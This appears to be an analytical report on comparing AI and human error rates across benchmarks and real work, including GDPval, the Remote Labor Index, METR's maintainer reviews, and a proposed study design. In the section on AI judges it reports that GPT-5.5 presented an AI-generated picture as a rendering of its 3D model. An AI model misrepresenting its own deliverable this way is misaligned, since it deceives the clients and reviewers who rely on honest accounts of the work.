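F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, g is the group and F is the distribution of the answers. Test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In item response theory, this means that each question has the same difficulty and discrimination for people and models.

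The condition fails if different questions are hard for models and for people. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models, and the estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. Some of the disagreement could come from the raters, because human difficulty was rated rather than measured from error rates. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies of other tests, in which models often preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though the extent varied widely between subjects and tests.

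Evidence from personality tests is more striking, though less relevant to ability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure seen in people's answers.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop interpreting models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. Counting wrong answers requires no theory of intelligence, so this objection doesn't apply to a gap ratio on a stated set of questions. It applies when someone uses that ratio to infer the gap on other questions.

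### Two profiles with the same average

The following scores are invented to show what happens when a model and a person have opposite strengths.

| Domain | Model's score | Person's score | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist facts | 95% | 45% | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 90% | 40% | 0.17 |
| Visual puzzles | 45% | 65% | 1.6 |
| Remembering last week's work | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 2.7 |

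The model and the person have the same average score, so the ratio of their average errors is 1. But the general gap with equal weights is 2.7. If we instead divide the person's error by the model's in each domain, the average is 4.4, and the person appears much worse than the model.

A geometric mean avoids this contradiction. It gives 0.68 in one direction and 1/0.68, or about 1.5, in the other. But it still hides that the model makes a tenth as many errors as the person in one domain and nine times as many in another.

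### Scales for what a task demands

Profiles are more useful if they predict performance on new tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to "5+".

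Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, following written rubrics, and checked samples of its ratings against human ratings. They gave this collection of questions, called ADeLe, to 15 language models and estimated each model's ability on each scale.

In an example with four scales, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. A person with abilities (2, 4, 2, 1) has the same total but should succeed. On a task with demands (0, 1, 4, 0), the outcomes should reverse.

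The method suits a comparison with people because the demand levels come from the rubrics, not from how often a group of test-takers succeeds. Zhou and colleagues point out that the results of item response theory and factor analysis depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks are in the sample. But the rubrics do not guarantee measurement invariance. To test for it, researchers would have to give people the same questions and check whether their success rate falls as each demand rises, as it does for models.

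The demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than the alternatives that Zhou and colleagues tried, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. An estimate for untested domains needs this kind of prediction. The profiles also changed unevenly between models. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the demand ratings to predict failures before a model answers.

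### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people more directly. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten abilities, each contributing up to 10 points to the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities based on factor analysis.

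| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 cannot be converted into a ratio of its errors to human errors, because the 100 points are a standard set by definition. No model can score more than 10 for an ability, however far it exceeds an educated adult, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for having no long-term memory storage. The cap suits a definition that requires a model to match people in everything, but it lets the total show only where models are behind. The scores also no longer describe the best systems, since both models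 are older than GPT-6 Astra.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the approach for specifying the people it compares models with and for drawing on a century of test construction. It criticises the definition for not stating whether success under prompting is enough. Zhou and colleagues had earlier argued that human constructs such as working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI systems. Without those two, GPT-5 would score 50 points out of 80, or 63%, so the objection affects the interpretation of the total more than the total itself. GPT-5 would still score zero for memory storage.

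### The spread behind a ratio of two

Branwen's claim that the general gap is greater than two could be true whether the gap is the same in every domain or varies widely. Suppose there are 100 domains of equal weight. If the gap ratio is 2.15 in every domain, the general gap is 2.15. It is also 2.15 if the ratio is 17 in ten domains and 0.5 in the other 90, where the model makes half as many errors as people.

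Someone deciding where to use the model would need to know which world is real, and the average alone doesn't show this. The standard deviation of the gap ratios does, since it is 0 in the first world and about 5 in the second. So does the share of domains with a ratio above 1, which is 100% in the first and 10% in the second.

The spread also determines how much can be learned from a few benchmarks. In the first world, one accurate benchmark is enough to measure the general gap. In the second, five benchmarks from randomly chosen domains have a 58% chance of missing all ten domains where people are far ahead, in which case they give a ratio of 0.5.

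## Comparisons on real work

METR expected models to do worse on real work than on benchmarks, as Branwen's missing premise requires, but had not measured the difference. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure it by having experts judge finished work. Models beat professionals in some of these studies and fail almost every job in others.

### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Experts compare the model's file with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

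In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models' work was approaching that of experts in quality. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's 2026 review for Epoch AI, gives the top scores as of February 2026. Judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% a tie.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives very different results. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the freelancer made a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. Three judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would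 accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written for the test | 240, mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and other office files | 3D models, video, designs, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result, 2025 | "Approaching" experts | 2.5% (Manus) |
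| Best result, February 2026 | 74% wins and ties (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

A later update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports a new best RLI score of 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Neither test has a second professional do the same job, so neither gives a human error rate. But two equally good professionals would each lose half the comparisons that do not end in a tie. With 14% ties, an equally good expert would lose 43% of the GDPval comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro lost 26%, for a gap ratio of 0.6. On the RLI, an equally good freelancer would lose at most 50%, and Fable 5 lost 84%, for a ratio of at least 1.7. If ties were so common that the second freelancer lost only 20%, the ratio would be 4.2.

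These ratios count lost comparisons as errors, but on GDPval the losing file may still be good enough to use. The RLI's human work is also probably better than usual. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard for the test, its builders started with 550 projects and filtered them partly for professional quality, which would probably have removed jobs that a freelancer had botched. As with LAMBADA, people succeed partly because of how the builders chose the items.

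### Length, context, output and grading

Most of the evidence suggests that project length does not explain the difference between RLI and GDPval results, even though RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

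Brand and Burnham also review APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. Its tasks take people only two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below the best on GDPval. Its builders had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the time people take on the tasks does not predict how the three tests rank by model score.

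GDPval and the RLI give the model similar context, so context can't explain much of the difference between them. In both, the model receives all the necessary information at the start, so it doesn't have to search through old files or learn a company's policies. It also can't ask questions. Brand and Burnham consider this more realistic for freelance projects than for office work. High scores on GDPval are therefore weaker evidence about whole office jobs than about the isolated tasks within them.

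The type of output is a better explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models, while most RLI projects require images, sound or 3D models. Early agents could still do some audio and image work. The few RLI projects they completed were mostly creative, especially sound effects, logos and other audio and image work, along with some writing and web scraping. Many projects failed because agents couldn't check what they had made, especially in complex visual or interactive work such as architecture and games. In one case, an agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 46% were of poor quality.

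Some agents used Linux computers, which do not run Photoshop or the professional design program Fusion 360. They had to use less capable programs, which made visual work harder. Agents in the first round also had only an hour for each project, while the professionals had taken 29 hours on average.

Differences in grading may also contribute to the gap. GDPval's judges choose the work they prefer, while RLI's judges decide whether a client would accept it. A polished report with one missing section could be preferred in GDPval but rejected in RLI. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how GDPval's organisers kept judges from relying on superficial qualities. But both tests use human judges and count ties in the model's favour, so grading alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 70 points.

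Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Agreement this high was easy to reach because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Judgments of work close to the standard matter most, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

### Failing a part and failing the whole

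As with OSWorld 2.0, scores on whole projects depend heavily on whether partly finished work earns credit. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, the top agent passes 45.9% of tasks but scores 77.4% on a measure that apparently includes partial credit. The leaderboard gives no human score.

A low success rate on whole projects does not by itself mean a larger gap ratio, because people's mistakes also add up. Suppose a job has several parts that must all be right. A person gets each part wrong 1% of the time and a model 10% of the time, independently of the other parts.

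| Parts in the job | Person's failures | Model's failures | Difference | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 56 points | 6.8 |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | 60 points | 2.5 |

The model fails more often on longer jobs, but the ratio of its failure rate to the human rate falls because the model's rate cannot exceed 100%. Whole jobs can have a higher ratio than their parts only if something else goes wrong, such as the model failing to detect its earlier mistakes. Showing this requires a human failure rate measured under the same review, which neither GDPval nor the RLI provides.

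### Code that passes its tests

Software lets researchers measure the difference between a benchmark and real work directly, because a program and a person can grade the same code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

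The model's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none could go into the project as submitted. Each had at least three kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, inadequate tests or badly formatted code.

Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests, and even if none of those four was acceptable, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 50%. The reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, who decide what code goes in. METR also didn't put human-written code through the same review, so the study can't show how often people would have failed.

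METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addresses these problems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a patch, or proposed code change, counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR had four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five AI models. The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

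The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches without knowing which patches humans had written. Their projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% in this review. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

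These results are enough to calculate a rough gap ratio. METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of issues. Without the adjustment for human patches, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower, at about 21%. METR also had maintainers rate how close each patch was to being acceptable, which is a more lenient standard.

| Standard | Human patches that fail | AI patches that fail | Gap ratio |
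|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the automated tests | 0% | 44% | Infinite |
| Maintainer would accept it | 32% | 79% | 2.5 |
| Rated at least 80% of the way | 15% | 68% | 4.5 |

The automated tests cannot give a useful ratio, because the benchmark's builders based them on the human patches, all of which pass. The models' patches fail review about 2.5 times as often as the human patches. Because there are only 47 human patches, the human failure rate could be from about 19% to 45%, so the ratio could be between 1.8 and 4.2. The ratio is higher under the more lenient standard, because more than half of the human failures would pass under it, but few of the models' failures would.

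METR warns against using its data to compare people and models directly. The human patches had already been through a real review, where developers can revise their work after feedback, while the models had only one attempt. A person's first draft would probably fail more than 32% of the time, which would lower the ratio. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR also favoured the models by deleting their leftover debugging files and telling reviewers to ignore missing tests.

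METR's study is the best available measure of how much a benchmark overstates performance, because the patches stay the same and only the grading changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these issues falls from about 50 minutes under automated grading to 8 minutes under maintainer review. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. But METR found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept.

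An AI judge can overstate performance as well. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched human judges on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had presented an AI-generated picture as a rendering of its 3D model, which a judge can discover only by opening the 3D file.

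### Two research projects by AI agents

Software issues usually come with a clear goal, but researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. For the other, the agent had to design a method for detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed.

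The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use per question and extra computing power for experiments. Each produced a paper, which one of the original authors graded as if reviewing it for a conference. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all of Kirgis's collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Both agents began with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled the question. The reviewer of one paper objected that a few failed attempts did not justify its claim that no such method could work.

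AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded to this criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two rejections are weak evidence for a large gap ratio, since human papers are often rejected too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so each must have accepted about a quarter of the papers. If 75% of human submissions are rejected, the ratio cannot exceed 1.3, and two randomly chosen human papers would both be rejected 56% of the time.

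The low scores and detailed reviews are therefore more informative than the rejections. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Why productivity is a different quantity

A gap ratio compares a model with a person, whereas productivity compares a person who uses AI with one who does not. The two can move in opposite directions. If a developer does the job by hand whenever the model fails, the expected time with AI is

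T = c + (1 − p) × H

where H is the time the job takes by hand, c is the time spent instructing the model and checking its work, and p is the chance that the work is usable. AI saves time only if p is greater than c / H.

If a job takes 78 minutes by hand and a person does it by hand whenever the model fails, a model that fails half the time reduces the expected time to 59 minutes, provided that instructing it and checking its work take 20 minutes. If instructing and checking take 75 minutes, a model that fails only 10% of the time increases the expected time to 83 minutes.

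Work that fails review can also save time if a person can repair it. In METR's 2025 study, none of the reviewed patches was acceptable as submitted. But METR estimated that those that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes to fix on average, compared with 78 minutes for an original developer to do an issue from scratch. A developer would therefore save time if instructing the model and finding the problems took less than 52 minutes. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only four patches.

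METR took these issues from a randomised trial it ran with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues. METR suggests that having to repair AI-written code that passes its tests may explain part of the slowdown. The trial does not show that the models made more errors than the developers, because the measured time also includes writing instructions and waiting for the AI.

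A follow-up has proved hard to interpret. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once. The time from start to finish on one task is then a poor measure of how much a developer gets done. If three tasks run in parallel and each takes twice as long as before, the developer still finishes 50% more work. A trial would also understate the benefit if developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. METR is considering other methods, including automated analysis of the records coding agents produce.

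### Replies and the change during 2026

The failures in these studies may come partly from how researchers ran the models. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code-quality problems, and the Center for AI Safety's update shows how much the set-up can affect results. The Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The best RLI score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%.

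The update does not separate the effect of the new models from that of the new set-up. Extra time and software alone may not have helped much, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.8% despite having a longer time limit and more programs than the first agents. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two new models. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, criticism from AI reviewers was available but did not lead to a good paper.

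The 15.8% figure is slightly uncertain. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported 16.1% in early July. US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still the highest of any model.

Another reply is that people fail the same reviews. The maintainers' 32% rejection rate for human patches and the NeurIPS experiments support this. Of these studies, only METR's from 2026 measured a human failure rate within the same review.

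A third problem is that these studies cover only some kinds of work. METR's studies are about software, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions in AI research. GDPval is limited to occupations with a lot of digital work. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. Results within the RLI also depend on how projects are weighted. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price because they were cheaper than average.

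The shortfall on the RLI has clearly shrunk during 2026, but the change looks much smaller when measured by error than by success. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best success rate rose sixfold, while the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 84.2%, a relative reduction of 14%. The lower bound on the gap ratio fell only from 1.95 to 1.7. The Center for AI Safety says none of the three Fable 5 projects it shows as examples would be acceptable as finished work.

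It is harder to tell whether the same has happened in software. METR's study of maintainers includes no model released in 2026, and its evidence on the trend before then is weak. Scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than on the automated tests, but the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant among models that were the best at their release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which automated tests miss.

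## A study that would settle the size of the general gap

The Redwood players predicted only English web text, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index paid a second professional to do the same jobs. To measure the general gap, researchers would have to test people and models on the same material in many domains. They would first have to decide which gap they want to measure.

### Choices that define the gap

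The size of the general gap depends on which domains a study includes, how it weights them, which people provide the human score and how it measures error. The weights could be equal, or they could be proportional to the volume of text in each domain or the hours people work in it. The next table gives invented error rates for one model and three groups of people.

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Model | Typical adult | Worker in the field | Best expert |
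|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 70% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Tax returns | 20% | 30% | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Scheduling a building site | 10% | 80% | 95% | 20% | 10% |

The same error rates give six different general gaps:

| Weights | Against a typical adult | Against a worker in the field | Against the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 0.49 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Equal | 0.52 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

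These are geometric means, which raise each gap ratio to the power of its weight and multiply the results. With equal weights, the gap against workers is 1.8 by the geometric mean and 2.2 by an ordinary average, so whether it is above two depends on which average is used. Researchers should make the geometric mean the main measure, since it treats the model and the person alike, but publish both.

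For tasks, if the question is when a model could do people's jobs, the most relevant choices are hours of work and workers in the field. For text, Branwen's wording better fits an ordinary reader and the volume of text. Researchers should choose one main definition before collecting data, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

### Why the domains have to be a random sample

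Psychologists faced a similar problem in experiments that use words. If an experiment finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, testing another thousand people would measure the difference between those words more precisely, but it would not show that nouns in general are easier to read. Clark (1973) called the mistake of generalizing from such a result the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which is also the title of his paper. An analysis that treats the words as a fixed effect supports conclusions about those words only. To generalize, the analysis has to treat them as a random effect, which means as a sample from a larger population, and allow for the chance that another sample would give a different result.

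The mistake can be serious. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that some common tests could report an effect at least ten times as often as intended. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that psychologists treat people as a random sample but rarely do the same for the materials, tasks and research sites they also want to generalise over. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares using a handful of images in a brain-scanning experiment to testing only five people in each condition, which most researchers would reject.

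Tests of language models can go wrong in the same way. In a 2025 study called GSM-Symbolic, researchers wrote 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. But the 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, so they are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models, treating the problems as a random sample, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the significance in four of the eight.

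*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population. Estimating the general gap requires a further step, generalizing from a few benchmarks to a population of domains.

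*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search systems, already treats datasets as random by letting the difficulty of each one vary. A study of the general gap would also have to let the gap itself vary, because a hard domain can raise the model's error and the human error together without changing the gap. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models on about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, includes a suitable term that lets each model do unexpectedly well or badly on each benchmark. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* shows that ignoring even slight variation in an effect between groups can raise the rate of false positives to about 20%.

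Drawing the domains at random also removes the bias from testing only domains that have benchmarks, because a domain's chance of being selected then doesn't depend on its gap.

### How many domains are enough

A simple model of the measured gap ratio in domain d is

log(measured ratio in d) = log G + u(d) + e(d)

G is the general gap, here a geometric mean. The term u(d) is the real difference between domain d and the average, with standard deviation τ (tau). The term e(d) is the error from testing only a limited number of items and people, with standard deviation s. If researchers average the logarithms over k randomly drawn domains, the standard error is

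√((τ² + s²) / k)

Longer tests reduce s, but only more domains can reduce the contribution of τ.

Suppose τ is 0.8 and the tests are so large that s is almost zero. If the general gap is 2, then 95% of domains have ratios between 0.4 and 9.6, and the model makes fewer errors than people in 19% of them. With five domains, the standard error on the log scale is 0.8/√5, or 0.36. The 95% interval for the general gap is then about 1 to 4, which comes from dividing and multiplying 2 by e^(1.96 × 0.36).

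| Domains | Standard error | 95% interval around a measured gap of 2 | With small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.7 to 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

The correction is necessary because researchers have to estimate τ from the same domains. With five domains, it replaces 1.96 with 2.78. With a single dataset, they could not estimate τ at all. Even if they knew that τ was 0.8, a perfectly measured ratio of 2 on one randomly chosen dataset would be compatible with a general gap anywhere from 0.4 to 9.6. Branwen had only one dataset, LAMBADA, and it was not randomly chosen.

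The value of 0.8 is a plausible guess. The standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is about 1.0 for the ratios of about 1.0 on ARC-AGI-1, 0.2 on ARC-AGI-2, 0.6 on GDPval, 1.7 on the Remote Labor Index and 2.5 in the maintainers' code reviews. But these ratios involve different models and different kinds of human baseline, which probably adds to the spread.

For a fixed budget, testing many domains briefly gives a more precise estimate of the gap than testing a few thoroughly. Suppose people fail 20% of tasks, the model fails 40%, and the budget covers 1,200 tasks. The interval around the measured gap, a factor of 2, is about 1.2 to 3.4 with 100 tasks in each of 12 domains, but about 1.6 to 2.6 with 20 tasks in each of 60 domains.

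A short test may include no human failures in some domain, which would make the gap ratio infinite. If people fail 5% of a domain's tasks, for example, there is a 13% chance that 40 human attempts will include no failures. Researchers can avoid this by fitting one statistical model to all the individual attempts, so that each domain's estimate also draws on data from the others. NIST demonstrates models of this type, which it describes as established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation.

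### The text-prediction version

To test the claim for text, researchers could list several hundred kinds of text, such as Spanish court judgments, Hindi film reviews and English messages between colleagues. They would draw 60 at random, with each kind's chance of selection in proportion to its weight. A plain average over the sample would then estimate the weighted average over the whole list.

The researchers would draw 100 passages at random from each kind, all written after the model's training data ended. People now write some text with language models, and such text may be unusually easy for a model to predict, so the researchers would need passages from writers who can show that they worked without AI. They would also have to exclude passages that quote older documents.

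Participants should predict whole words so they don't need to learn a model's tokens. The model's probability for a word is the product of its probabilities for the word's tokens, including the one that marks where the word ends. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the word has a probability of 0.4. Chinese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so researchers would have to agree on word boundaries or use single characters.

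The participants would be ordinary readers of each language and, as a separate group, specialists who regularly read that kind of text. Both groups would get an hour of paid training on the scoring rule and a bonus for accuracy. The researchers would have to state clearly that they recruited readers for each language, because this makes the human score better than that of one person tested on everything.

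Each participant would do two things. First, they would guess words one at a time, which gives an accuracy that does not depend on how well they can state probabilities. On other passages, they would give the odds between the true word and an alternative, as in Redwood's second game. Three changes would make those odds more reliable:

- About 40 alternatives for each passage, where the Redwood game had about ten.
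- Extra buttons for probabilities below 1% and above 99%.
- Some alternatives from other people's guesses as well as from a model, so that words people favour come up often enough.

A participant can judge only one pair per passage, because the true word appears in every pair. Each passage therefore needs 40 different people.

The models should go through the same procedure as the humans, with the same alternatives and buttons. Shlegeris and colleagues checked their method on two small models with known losses. A larger study should include models whose loss is close to the human estimate, because the size of the method's error depends on how much the predictor differs from the model that supplies the alternatives.

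The entropy floor is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can observe it. It can be no higher than the lowest loss that any predictor, including combinations of models and people, achieves on the passages. Fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes gives a rough estimate of the floor for each kind of text. The choice of floor can change whether the gap is above two, though not whether the model is better or worse than people, so researchers should report the gap for a range of possible floors.

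### The task version

For tasks, the list of domains could be an official list of occupations. Researchers would draw 60 occupations, each with a probability proportional to the total hours people work in it. They would then contact workers at random moments over several weeks, ask what they were doing, and choose 20 of the reported tasks from each occupation. This method avoids favoring tasks that are cheap to run and easy to mark. It selects long tasks more often than short ones, which is correct if the weights are hours of work.

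For each task, the researchers would collect the instructions and files, then give them to the model and to two other workers in the same occupation. The model and the workers would have the same tools and deadline, and someone to answer questions, as an employee usually has. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how much time they allowed human participants. This study should report its deadline too, because the gap may change with it.

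Two graders from the occupation would then judge each piece of work without knowing who had produced it. They would decide whether an employer could use it as is and, separately, whether it needed only minor corrections. Because graders might still recognise a model's style, the researchers should ask them to guess which work came from the model. If the graders were often right, their judgments might reflect their opinion of AI as well as the quality of the work.

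Another choice is whether to count physical tasks such as bricklaying, which a language model cannot do. Suppose half of all hours are physical work, which people fail 20% of the time and the model fails every time, for a ratio of 5. If the ratio for desk work is 0.8, the general gap is 0.8 without physical work and 2.0 with it. Publishing both figures would stop readers from mistaking one for the other.

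### Human hours

The Redwood games can be used to estimate the time and pay the text version would require. Players made roughly 100 guesses an hour in the first game. In the second, they earned $15 for 120 comparisons, which took about 30 minutes, or about 240 an hour. With 60 kinds of text, 100 passages of each and 40 comparisons per passage, the comparisons would take one group of participants about 1,000 hours. Making 500 guesses for each kind of text would take another 300 hours.

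Training adds more to the estimate for specialists than to the one for ordinary readers, because the study needs more specialists. A sample covering ten languages needs only 400 ordinary readers, but 60 kinds of text with 40 specialists each require 2,400 specialists. The estimates for tasks assume that each job takes a person seven hours, the average in GDPval.

| Part of the study | Human hours |
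|---|---|
| Text, ordinary readers | 1,700 |
| Text, specialists | 3,700 |
| Two human attempts at each of 1,200 tasks | 16,800 |
| Grading, at six hours per task | 7,200 |
| Collecting and preparing tasks, at three hours each | 3,600 |
| Total | 33,000 |

This is about 18 years of full-time work for one person. At Redwood's rate of $30 an hour, it would cost about $1 million, though many professionals would charge more. If the average job took 29 hours, as in the Remote Labor Index, the total would rise to about 86,000 hours.

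The estimate of human loss for any one kind of text would still be rough. Ren and colleagues concluded that a stable estimate from Shannon's game may need about 1,000 predictions at each context length. Averaging over 60 kinds of text would reduce the random error but not any bias in the procedure.

### Existing projects

The nearest published plan comes from Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and proposes testing each with several tasks that developers have not seen. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. The human baseline would come from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI system.

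This plan would fix many faults of existing human baselines, but it would not measure the general gap. The faculties are categories of mental ability, not a random sample of work or text, and the proposal gives no results. The plan would also report the percentage of people that a system outperforms, which can't be converted into a gap ratio. If everyone in the sample had an error rate between 10% and 12%, a model with a 13% error rate would outperform nobody, even though its gap ratio would be only about 1.2. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues add that such tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

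Most benchmarks are much further from what the study needs. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. They examined construct validity, or whether a test measures what its builders claim. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. A human baseline appeared in 32.4%, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If these three practices were unrelated, about four of the 445 benchmarks would use all three. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

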